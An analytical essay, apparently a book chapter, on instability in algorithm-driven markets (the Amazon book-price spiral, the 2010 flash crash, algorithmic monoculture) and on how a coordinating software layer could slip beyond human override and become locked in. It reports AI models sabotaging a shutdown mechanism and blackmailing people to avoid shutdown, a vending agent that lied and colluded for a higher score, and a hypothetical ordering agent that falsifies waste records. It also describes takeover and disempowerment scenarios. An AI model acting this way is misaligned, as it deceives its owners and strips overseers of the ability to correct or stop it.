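Bids also fail to express some of what participants want. An AI agent may need a processor and a data feed at the same time and have no use for either alone. If it bids for them separately, it may win only one and waste the money. Bids for packages would solve this, but ten items can form 1,023 different packages. *Real-Time AI Service Economy* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets for AI services that depend on one another. Prices settled when the dependencies branched like a tree and oscillated when they cut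 across one another. When intermediaries sold the complicated combinations as ready-made bundles, price swings fell by as much as 70–75%.

People outside the market submit no bids. Only some PJM states charge plants for carbon emissions, and those charges made up 4.4% of the average energy price in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics. In the other states, plants' offers include no carbon charge, so the optimiser treats their emissions as free.

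When participants help write the rules, their motives also matter. A majority of PJM's market participants, though not of its utilities, chose the single price that failed in 1997. A better voting system could not have avoided the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that with three or more options, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any reasonable voting method that does not make one person a dictator.

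PJM's capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available in future years, show how much money can depend on a rule. After Pennsylvania's governor complained about high prices, PJM agreed to a price ceiling and floor for two auctions. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) calculates that the auction for 2027/2028 would have cost $26.3 billion under the demand curve PJM had originally proposed, instead of the actual $16.4 billion.

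The same report estimates that existing and expected data centres added $23.1 billion to the cost of three capacity auctions, and other customers pay much of it. The auctions could price this demand, but households could not use them to bid for a rule requiring data centres to supply their own power. The monitor wants PJM to adopt such a rule, and thinks the decision to connect large data centres when capacity is short is a matter for public regulation.

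## Instability when many algorithms react to one another

A pricing program that works well alone can become unstable when a rival starts using one too. In the first strawberry example, the program's gain and the market's response determined whether the price settled. Once other sellers use pricing software, their programs become part of that response.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers asking over a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reports his explanation that once a day one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

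Each rule makes some sense on its own. Slightly undercutting a rival attracts buyers who want the lowest price. Bordeebook had over 128,000 customer ratings and profnath just over 8,000, so bordeebook could hope to charge extra for its reputation. A reader commenting on Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, pointed out that pricing above a rival also lets a seller list a book it does not own and buy the rival's copy if an order arrives.

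Together, the rules multiplied both prices in every full round by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At one round a day, a price of $100 passes $1,000 after 10 days and $1 million after 39, and reaches about $23.4 million after 52. The recorded peak was $23,698,655.93, on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. On 23 April, Anderson found that the price had risen to $237.19. Three days later profnath had dropped out, and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, although a larger seller had a copy in better condition for $197.67.

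The two strawberry shops in the pricing section also reacted to each other, but their prices settled. Each charged 4 + q/4 when its rival charged q, so if one shop added a dollar, the other added 25 cents, and the first then had reason to add only about 6 cents. When bordeebook added a dollar, the two sellers' rules turned that into an increase of $1.27. Prices set by rules like these settle only if the two responses to a one-dollar increase multiply to less than one.

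The shops' formula also contains a 4, which comes from their costs and their customers' demand. The booksellers' rules used only each other's prices, so they had no sensible price to settle at. If both sellers had undercut by 0.17%, their prices would have drifted towards zero. A minimum and a maximum price would have stopped either spiral.

Neither seller could have found the fault by testing its own program alone. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between AI agents can cause failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach". But in this case, a price cap at either company would have contained the failure, because each seller's rule depended on the other's price.

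### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In financial markets, programs do much of the buying as well as the selling, so absurd prices can lead to real trades, whereas nobody had to buy the book priced at $23 million. On 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the day in an official report. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's summary.

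Share prices had already been falling because of fears about European government debt. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, then worth about $50,000. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the buy orders waiting in that market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using both staff and programs that took account of price and time. This time the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

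Such a rule should keep a large sale small relative to the market. But the program's own sales add to the volume, and so does anyone who resells the contracts. Suppose other trading comes to 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading, including the sale itself. Then:

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (20,000 + m × this minute's sales)

| Contracts traded for each one sold (m) | Program's sales per minute |
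|---|---|
| 1 | settle at about 2,000 |
| 5 | settle at about 3,300 |
| 10 | settle at 18,000 |
| 12 | keep growing |

The limit is 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11. Above it, the program's selling speeds up without any new seller entering the market.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes. Other firms bought the cheap contracts and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. The high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth, trading over 27,000 in 14 seconds but buying only about 200 more than they sold. Despite this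 volume, the remaining buy orders were worth only $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and that an auction set the price at which trading resumed. Buyers came back and the price stabilised. By 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

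Individual shares went through a second crisis. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programs that paused trading after a sudden price move so that staff could check for errors. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed many buyers at once. Some orders to sell at any price were then filled at a cent, against placeholder bids that dealers post only because they are required to quote a price. The exchanges agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels. Even so, more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

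### The dispute over the cause

The official report starts its sequence of events with the selling program, but others were also selling heavily. In the 13 minutes to 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, while all investors with longer-term aims sold more than 80,000 and bought only about 50,000. The program then sold its remaining 40,000 in roughly six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. So its selling could push the price down sharply only when buyers were scarce.

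High-frequency trading is the other main suspected cause of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues examined account-level E-mini transactions from the day of the crash and the three days before. High-frequency traders had never held more than about 4,000 contracts, or 6,000 together with slower intermediaries, so the two groups could not have absorbed an imbalance of 30,000. High-frequency traders tended to buy in the same second as the price rose and sell in the same second as it fell, and they did not change this pattern during the crash. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile.

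An algorithm can contribute to instability even if its own behavior doesn't change. The strawberry program became unstable at k = 0.3 when customers grew more sensitive to price, although its code was the same. Similarly, a trading rule that does no harm when there are plenty of buyers can make a price fall worse when there are few.

Other researchers emphasise different parts of the day. Easley, Lopez and O'Hara found abnormal order flow hours earlier, of a kind that tends to lose dealers money. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual trading link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. They also found that half the orders from the mutual fund's program were market orders, which trade at once. This contradicts the data company Nanex's claim that the program only waited for buyers. Most of these explanations concern the supply of buyers, which the selling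 program did not measure. Whichever explanation is right, a limit on how far the program could push the price would have slowed its selling.

### India's closing auction in 2026

Auctions helped to restart trading in 2010, but they can be unstable too. On 3 August 2026, India's market regulator, SEBI, introduced a short auction to set the closing prices of shares that have futures and options. While orders arrive, the exchange publishes an indicative price, the price at which the auction would clear if it ended at that moment. IANS's *CAS drama* (2026) reports that on 15 September the indicative level of the Nifty, a leading share index, fell 2.2% before the index closed 1.2% down. IANS's *Expiry-day volatility continues as Nifty slips 2.2 pc during CAS* (2026) reports that two weeks later the indicative level again fell 2.2%, but the index closed only 0.28% down.

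Traders reported disrupted algorithmic trades in the first month of India's new closing auction, according to Outlook Money's *Sebi to review derivative settlement price methodology following CAS rollout* (2026). Lai (2026) reports in *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* that Ashishkumar Chauhan, the head of India's National Stock Exchange, blamed algorithms for the turmoil and told traders to retrain them instead of asking for a different auction. Programs built for the old closing procedure could well have misread the new one.

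Policy Circle's *SEBI closing auction exposes a derivatives settlement flaw* attributes the swings to the rules instead. The auction's closing price also determined what expiring futures and options paid, so a small change in that price could be worth a lot to someone holding them. This better explains why the swings came on expiry days. SEBI proposed basing those payments wholly or partly on the last half hour of ordinary trading, and barring traders from cancelling orders priced more than 1% away from a reference price. It revised the auction in October, according to Business Today's *What changes for investors post revision of new Closing Auction System* (2026). Software may still have enlarged the swings, but measuring its effect would require records of which programs placed and cancelled the orders.

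### Shared models and shared mistakes

Programs can also destabilise a market without reacting to one another, if they all make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 100 shops forecast how many crates of strawberries they need, and each forecast is typically wrong by 10 crates. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the supplier's total is typically wrong by 10 × √100 = 100 crates. If every shop uses the same model and data, so that the errors are identical, the total is wrong by 1,000. Even slight similarity matters. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two shops' errors, the typical error in the total is:

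10 × √(100 × (1 + 99 × 0.1)) ≈ 330 crates

Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar algorithms algorithmic monoculture. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured it by giving people and 16 language models open-ended tasks such as naming a city. Some were asked only for a valid answer, some to match an unseen partner's answer, and others to differ from it. When trying to match, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When trying to differ, the copies still matched 27% of the time and the people 4%.

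The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but this fails if both copies choose the same obscure answer. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference. Models did better when they first wrote a long list of answers and then picked one at random. A setting that makes a model's output more random also helped, though it made matching harder.

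These laboratory games involved no trading. To show how monoculture could matter in a market, Ballestero and colleagues calculate an example in which two firms each want to hire a quarter of all applicants, and half the applicants are highly productive. If one firm's AI assesses CVs and the other's assesses letters, 73% of the people hired are highly productive. If both assess the same document, the figure is 69%, because both firms reject good applicants whose document is misleading.

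Chinese technology shares, which swung violently in July 2026, may offer a market example. Many people blamed quantitative funds, which trade by formula. Huxiu's *跌停潮之后* (2026) argues that the funds did not start the fall, since Korean and US technology shares fell too and other institutions sold more actively. In its account, the funds squeezed several weeks of adjustment into a few trading days because they used similar risk limits and signals for choosing shares. This is plausible, but the simultaneous falls abroad make the funds' contribution hard to isolate.

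Newer AI traders could cause the same instability. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that autonomous trading agents could amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

### Behaviour that spreads between agents

Agents that behave differently at first could become alike by copying one another. Agents running the same model may share a mistake from the start, but a copied habit would begin with one agent and spread to others that can see its work, such as its messages or shared records. The habit could therefore appear long after a company had tested each agent alone.

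Suppose a retailer has an ordering agent in every store, and one of them learns to improve its waste figures by recording spoiled strawberries as stolen. If the other agents can read its records, they may start doing the same, and reported waste would fall across the chain. Comparing stores would not reveal the problem, because every store's figures would be wrong in the same way. Agents at competing firms usually see much less of one another's work, so such copying is more likely within one company or on a shared platform.

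### When automation steadies a market

Several Chinese quantitative funds told critics that their programs steady a panicking market because they have no emotions. There is a good case for this in ordinary conditions, since fast traders quickly close gaps between related prices and let sellers trade at once instead of waiting for a buyer. High-frequency traders and slower intermediaries accounted for about 45% of E-mini trading in the three days before the flash crash, and they absorbed some of the early selling even during the crash.

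Even a program without emotions has risk limits. According to Huxiu, quantitative funds are net suppliers of liquidity in normal times, but in extreme conditions their risk controls force them to sell more than their strategies would otherwise buy. Automation can therefore dampen small disturbances but worsen a large one, so years of calm trading are weak evidence of how a market will behave when many programs reach their limits together.

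### When diversity helps

Variety among algorithms helps reduce shared mistakes. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, pairs of different language models agreed less often than copies of one model, but more often than people did. Variety also helps in a crash if some traders have looser limits or longer horizons, because those traders can buy when others have to sell.

Using different programs does not stop them from overreacting to one another. The two booksellers used different rules, and their price rose into the millions, whereas two copies of profnath's rule would have lowered it slowly. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical electricity grid with AI traders, where the dangers include herding among trading agents and chaotic prices among agents of different kinds. The scenario provides no evidence of how likely either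 danger is, but the book listing shows that different programs can drive prices out of control. Mixing models did not reliably lower prices in the collusion experiments either.

Programs from different suppliers may also behave more alike than they seem to. If ten funds use ten different models but all must sell after a 5% loss, they will sell together. An exchange would learn more about how varied its traders are from the prices at which their programs stop buying than from a list of their models.

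## How a coordinating layer could become autonomous

During the flash crash of 2010, a five-second halt in trading was enough to bring buyers back. The exchange had built that safeguard in advance and could easily do without five seconds of trading. A firm or a whole industry, however, might come to depend on its software so heavily that nobody could pause it without serious harm. People often describe this danger as the software becoming autonomous, but they use the word in three senses.

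### Three senses of "autonomous"

A program is autonomous in the weakest sense if it acts without approval. A reorder system that sends its orders straight to the warehouse does this, and so does every pricing agent. The owner can still switch such a program off.

The program is autonomous in a stronger sense when the people nominally in charge cannot override it in practice, even if they keep every legal right to do so.

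"Autonomous" can also mean that a program pursues goals nobody gave it and may resist correction. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Neither result comes from a deployed business.

A program can become impossible to override in practice even if it has no goals of its own. Suppose a grocer has relied for ten years on an ordering program that is a fixed formula with a stock target for each product. The buyers who once placed the orders have left, and the stores no longer have room for spare stock. If the grocer switched the program off, the shelves would be empty within days, so the grocer leaves it on even when it orders badly.

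A coordinating layer could become autonomous without any single system being in charge. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave it. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, because it continues despite interference and does not depend on who performs which step. He thinks competition between firms can work the same way. If one firm slows its automation, its rivals take its customers and automation continues.

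In a case like this, neither people nor any program can choose the outcome, so the software has not taken control from people. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

### Four premises

The argument that a control layer could end up beyond override has four premises:

1. The software makes decisions faster than people can review them, or in greater numbers.
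2. Firms that keep slower human review lose business to firms that drop it.
3. The layer's combined objective, meaning the result that its programs together tend to produce, departs from what the affected people want.
4. The people nominally in charge cannot reset the programs at a cost they can bear.

If the premise about resetting is true, that alone is enough to put the layer beyond override. The premises about review and competition explain how firms could lose the ability to override it without anyone intending that, and the premise about the combined objective explains why the loss would matter.

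Critch presents much of this argument as a story. Competing companies sell software that advises managers, and managers discover it can do nearly all their work. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and utilities, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies. Each company roughly aims to maximise production, but its exact objective is encoded in a large network that nobody can read. Because the web sells people plentiful cheap goods, nobody can easily prove in court that it does harm. By the time people want to stop it, they depend on it for basic needs. In one version, governments could shut it down only by fighting a civil war. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive, and humanity dies out.

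Critch varies the details. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, and banks are either bypassed or automate themselves. Every version ends the same way, and he concludes that competitive pressure causes this outcome, rather than any particular company. But he also assumes in every version that faster automation wins and that governments fall behind, so the shared ending supports his conclusion less than it may seem to. The stories illustrate how these assumptions could fit together without showing how likely they are.

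*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why an economy might stop serving people even if no AI ever sought power. It argues that people now influence the economy in two ways. They steer it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence it because firms need workers and have to pay them, and workers spend their wages on things they want. When the paper was written, about 60% of US output went to pay for labour, and consumer spending made up about 70% of output.

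If AI replaced most labour, wages would no longer give people this influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two results. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies could also use their growing wealth to influence it.

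*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The objection applies mainly to claims about the whole economy, which require AI to replace most human work. The grocer in the example lost the ability to override a fixed formula, so the owners of a control layer in one industry could lose control of it even if technological progress stopped.

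### Do decisions outrun review?

Suppose a grocer has 500 stores with 20,000 products each, and its software sets every price once a week, for a total of 10 million prices. A person who spends 30 seconds on each price can check 4,800 in a 40-hour week, so the grocer would need more than 2,000 reviewers to check them all. If the software flags only the 10,000 most unusual prices, two people can check nearly all of them.

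Firms have already stopped reviewing many decisions one by one. Some landlords let RealPage's software accept its own recommendations, and in the 2010s Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel" programme moved forecasting, ordering and some price negotiation from its retail staff to software. In both cases, software acted without a person approving each decision. But Amazon owned its software and could change it, so the programme is not evidence that the company lost the ability to override it.

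To keep an override, people do not have to check every decision. They need to notice when the results are going wrong, and to do so early enough to act. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that even this is getting harder. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the work falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long the results take to appear. They sort tasks into four zones:

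| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A weekly strawberry order belongs in the safe industrial zone, since the grocer soon learns whether the fruit sold. A ten-year contract with a grower is closer to the runaway risk zone. An agent could draft it in minutes, but the grocer might not discover a bad clause for years. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular AI products produced things people could check in seconds, such as chat replies and images. They expect slow checking to become a bigger problem as agents take on longer tasks.

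Firms may also run short of people who can check the work. Junior staff learn to recognise a bad order by placing hundreds of ordinary ones, so a firm that automates the ordinary orders trains fewer future reviewers. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Experienced staff also turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

A second AI that reviews an agent's work may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 10,000 orders wrong. A reviewer that catches 90% of the errors leaves 10, but one that misses most of the same errors as the agent and catches only 10% leaves 90.

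Anthropic ran into this problem in Project Vend, a trial in which a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The company added an AI "CEO" to stop Claudius from being too generous (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The CEO refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. According to Anthropic, the CEO judged poorly partly because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius.

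The premise about review is therefore true of individual decisions. Whether people can still check the overall results depends on the task, but they usually can for prices and stock.

### Shops run by AI agents

If human review makes businesses less competitive, those that remove most of it should do well. Anthropic and Andon Labs, its partner in Project Vend, have tried letting language models run small businesses, with mixed results.

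Claudius lost money in the first phase, when staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. In the second phase it had newer models and better tools, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure, checking prices and delivery times before it made an offer. Showing Claudius what each item had cost also helped.

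People still did a great deal. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. Staff also had to stop it from agreeing to an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 US law, and from hiring a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. When it announced that an employee had been elected CEO, the project's overseers had to take back control. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later talked it into giving away its entire inventory.

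Andon Labs had similar trouble with its other agents. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of them had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly intervened.

In 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive, while other agents handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. Co-founder Lukas Petersson says the arrangement has no human "decision-makers".

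Neither business has done well. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. The San Francisco shop gave its AI manager, Luna, $100,000 to work with. Five months after it opened, $60,000 was left, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

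Luna also has less authority than its title suggests. In August, it recommended dismissing a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, though headlines announced that Luna had fired the worker (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. A clerk who sometimes ignores Luna's instructions told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store" (quoted by Slashdot).

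These trials are too small to show much. Nobody ran a comparable shop with a human manager, and a store that sells board games, soap dispensers and a few snacks might struggle under any manager. But the trials provide no evidence that dropping human review gives a shop an advantage, and in the more successful one, people approved the purchases and imposed procedures.

Agents do better in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has models run a simulated vending business for a year and ranks them by their final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at about $11,200. The simulation leaves out much of what went wrong in the real shops, such as customers who invent new tricks every week. Still, agents that manage money this well could soon make a real shop profitable, so the losses of 2026 are weak evidence of how agents will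 perform in later years.

### Does competition penalise review?

Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to put companies at a significant disadvantage, and perhaps to make them uncompetitive. The size of the disadvantage depends on whether human review raises expenses or reduces sales.

If review only costs money, its effect can be slow. Suppose a firm grows in proportion to the share of its income that it reinvests. It reinvests 95% and spends the rest on review, while its rivals reinvest 99%. By the time its rivals have grown 10,000-fold, it has grown about 6,900-fold. It is 31% smaller than it would have been if it had also reinvested 99%, which is a real loss but not a ruinous one.

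Competition puts the most pressure on firms to reduce human review in markets that reward speed. A trader who waits for a manager's approval may lose every race to a faster rival, and an advertiser who waits even a second misses the auction. In groceries, where many shops still change prices weekly, a day's review does little harm. Changes to market rules, such as the introduction of batch auctions, can reduce the pressure in fast markets.

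A firm may also drop review because other people bear part of the cost of its mistakes. Suppose an unreviewed order has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 dollars, and a review that prevents the loss costs 4 dollars. The expected loss is 10 dollars, so the review is worth doing. But if the firm bears only 30% of the loss, skipping the review costs it an average of 3 dollars and saves it 4. Catalini and colleagues argue that incentives like this make unverified deployment rational for each firm while hidden risks build up for everyone. They propose making firms liable for more of the harm. In this example, the firm would review the order if it bore more than 40% of the loss.

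Even where dropping review would be profitable, firms may be slow to do it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This is a strong objection to any forecast of sudden change, because contracts, habits and training take time to alter, and a manager who distrusts a program can delay it for years.

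New firms, however, have no old habits to change, and Andon Labs has begun offering a platform meant to run entire companies. If firms run this way become profitable, they could replace competitors that are slow to adapt. Slow organisations are also slow to remove software they have adopted. The objection is therefore a better reason to think that people have time to act than to think that they can delay.

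### Does the combined result depart from what people want?

The premise about the combined objective may hold even though owners still choose what their software maximises. Hadfield and Koh compare choosing an objective to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. An agent fills the gaps in ways its owner did not foresee, and its training may leave it pursuing something slightly different from what the owner specified. They conclude that although AI agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

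In the simulated vending business, for example, Claude Opus 5 "lied and colluded" its way to a high score, according to a TechCrunch post reproduced in LampLighter's *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (2026). The model's goal was to make money, but an owner who wanted an honest business would have had to say so and then check that the model complied.

Shopping agents can also distort prices, even if none of them is dishonest. In the first strawberry market, shops wanted 100 − 2p crates, growers brought 3p, and the price settled at 20 dollars. Suppose the shops now leave their buying to agents that all order 10 crates too many between them, whatever the price:

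110 − 2p = 3p, so p = 22

The price rises by 2 dollars and growers supply 66 crates instead of 60, although nobody wants more strawberries. Hadfield and Koh point out that independent mistakes by many small buyers could average out, but a bias shared by agents built on the same model would not. The shared forecasting errors described earlier don't average out either.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents know the people they represent. Employees each spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and agents then traded books for them. When an agent ranked pairs of books, it agreed with its person 61% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about people's tastes. This kind of error can occur even if agents have no goals of their own, and longer conversations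 might reduce it.

Hadfield and Koh also describe a much more extreme model by Ely and Szentes. Machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves, and a few "mutant" machines copy themselves unusually fast. If buyers cannot reliably tell the mutants from ordinary machines, the mutants take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero. The outcome resembles the production web, but the model specifies a mechanism that economists can examine. The main lesson is about verification, because buyers would not pay for the mutants if they could identify them cheaply.

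Customers can limit how far a business departs from what they want. The San Francisco shop stocked things few people needed and drew few customers. Customers have this power while they account for most spending and can go elsewhere. Tenants have less of it in a city where most large landlords use the same rent software, and consumers would have even less in an economy where automated companies sold mainly to one another.

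Courts can also discipline firms, as when the RealPage settlement forced the company to change its software. Veitch (2025) nevertheless argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI is moving beyond the law's reach. He thinks an AI agent's actions can be neither legal nor illegal, because the agent is not a legal person, has no intentions a court can judge and does not fear punishment.

Veitch's argument goes too far for most current software, because a court can hold the company that runs the program responsible. Luna's staff, for instance, are legally employees of Andon Labs. The argument is stronger for the agents he describes that hold their own funds on a blockchain, since there may be no owner to sue. A more common problem is that a court can order a change but may be unable to tell whether it has happened. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Governing Well in the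 Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to assess whether a system is transparent.

The premise about the combined objective is not hard to satisfy. The pricing experiments produced prices that were good for sellers and bad for buyers, and polluting industries did harm long before they used software. When a firm's owners can still change the result, the problem for everyone else is the owners' power. The owners have lost control too only when they also want a different result and cannot get it, as happened to the two booksellers whose pricing rules drove a price into the millions.

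### Were markets ever under control?

Some critics reject the whole argument because, they say, people cannot lose control they never had. If markets have always worked without a controller, as in Hayek's account, then adding software to them seems to take no control away from people.

This answers anyone who imagines that people used to direct the economy, but people can control the rules behind prices without choosing each price, as PJM did when it replaced a pricing rule that had failed. Governments have also closed exchanges, broken up monopolies and banned products. They could do so because people still knew how to run things another way and the disruption was bearable. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the worst economic systems of the past needed human workers, so they tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. An economy that no longer needed human labour would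 lack that limit.

The objection also helps show that the argument depends most on its premise about resetting. Markets have long involved more decisions than anyone could review, rewarded firms for cutting corners, and produced results that many people disliked. Societies have lived with this partly because they could change the rules when the results became bad enough. The new danger is that people could see the harm and agree on a remedy, but be unable to bear the consequences of applying it.

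That premise also has the least evidence. Anthropic could have closed its office shop at any time with little loss, and Andon Labs can do the same with Luna. The software in both trials acts without approval but is easy to stop. The landlords who used RealPage kept collecting rent after the settlement changed its software. None of these cases resembles that of the grocer who cannot fill the shelves without its program.

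A reset can also be affordable for a whole industry but not for a firm acting alone. Suppose ten competing firms would each gain 5 million dollars a year if all of them restored human review, but a firm that did so alone would lose 20 million to its rivals. Each firm's managers could want the change and still refuse to go first. An agreement among the firms or a rule from a regulator would solve the problem if someone could check compliance. Without either, every firm would keep the legal right to switch off its software, but none could afford to do so alone.

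## Why the layer becomes hard to remove

Lock-in is a state in which leaving a system costs more than staying, even if a better one exists. The grocer that cannot fill its shelves without its ordering program is locked in, although it could have left easily in the first year. Suppose a rival program would save the grocer 250,000 dollars a year. If it plans five years ahead, the move is worth 1.25 million dollars. The cost of moving depends on how long it has used the old program:

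| Source of lock-in | What leaving involves | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching costs | Installing the new program and retraining staff | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Network effects | Rebuilding links that suppliers made for the old program | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Accumulated data | Working without the history that the old vendor holds | 30,000 | 250,000 |
| Lost skills | Hiring buyers who can place orders during the change | 0 | 350,000 |
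| Physical and contractual redesign | Renting storage space and paying penalties | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Total | | 400,000 | 1,500,000 |

The grocer should switch after one year but not after ten, even if the old program has not improved. The vendor could also raise its fee by up to 50,000 dollars a year before leaving became worthwhile.

### How chance can pick the winner

Network effects can lock in a whole market as well as a single firm. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled the process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* and in a better-known 1989 paper.

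Suppose firms choose one after another between two ordering systems. Wholesalers value system A at 10 and B at 8, and retailers value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a system's value, because it is one more firm to exchange orders with. If A leads by d adopters, its advantage over B is:

for a wholesaler: 2 + 0.5d

for a retailer: −2 + 0.5d

The retailer's figure is positive once d is more than 4. From then on both types choose A, so its lead can only grow. The same happens with B if it gets more than four ahead. Until one system is that far ahead, wholesalers choose A and retailers choose B, so each new firm changes the lead by one. If the two types are equally likely to come next, the market locks in to one system after 25 firms on average, and which system it is depends on the order in which the firms arrived.

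The system that suits fewer firms can win. If 60% of arriving firms are retailers, B would serve the market better, but A still wins about 12% of the time.

Now suppose 100 firms, 60 of them retailers, all use A, and each firm gains 0.5 for every other firm using the same option. A retailer gets 8 + 49.5 = 57.5 from A. It would get 59.5 if everyone moved to B, but only 10 if it moved alone.

### Does lock-in preserve bad systems?

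The economists Margolis and Liebowitz think markets rarely get stuck in this way. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995), they accept that past choices persist and that people sometimes regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew, but they don't consider either a market failure. According to the Mises Institute's summary of their argument, lock-in is a market failure only if people know that a better system is available and still can't coordinate a move to it. Margolis and Liebowitz call the assumptions behind such cases "highly restrictive and implausible". Their 1998 encyclopedia article adds that claims of inferior lock-in in private markets have no empirical support.

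The example with 100 firms helps explain their confidence. If everyone moved to B, the 60 retailers would gain 2 each and the 40 wholesalers would lose 2 each, for a net gain of 40. If organising the move cost less than 40, B's owner could compensate the wholesalers and still make a profit. If it cost more, staying with A would be the right decision.

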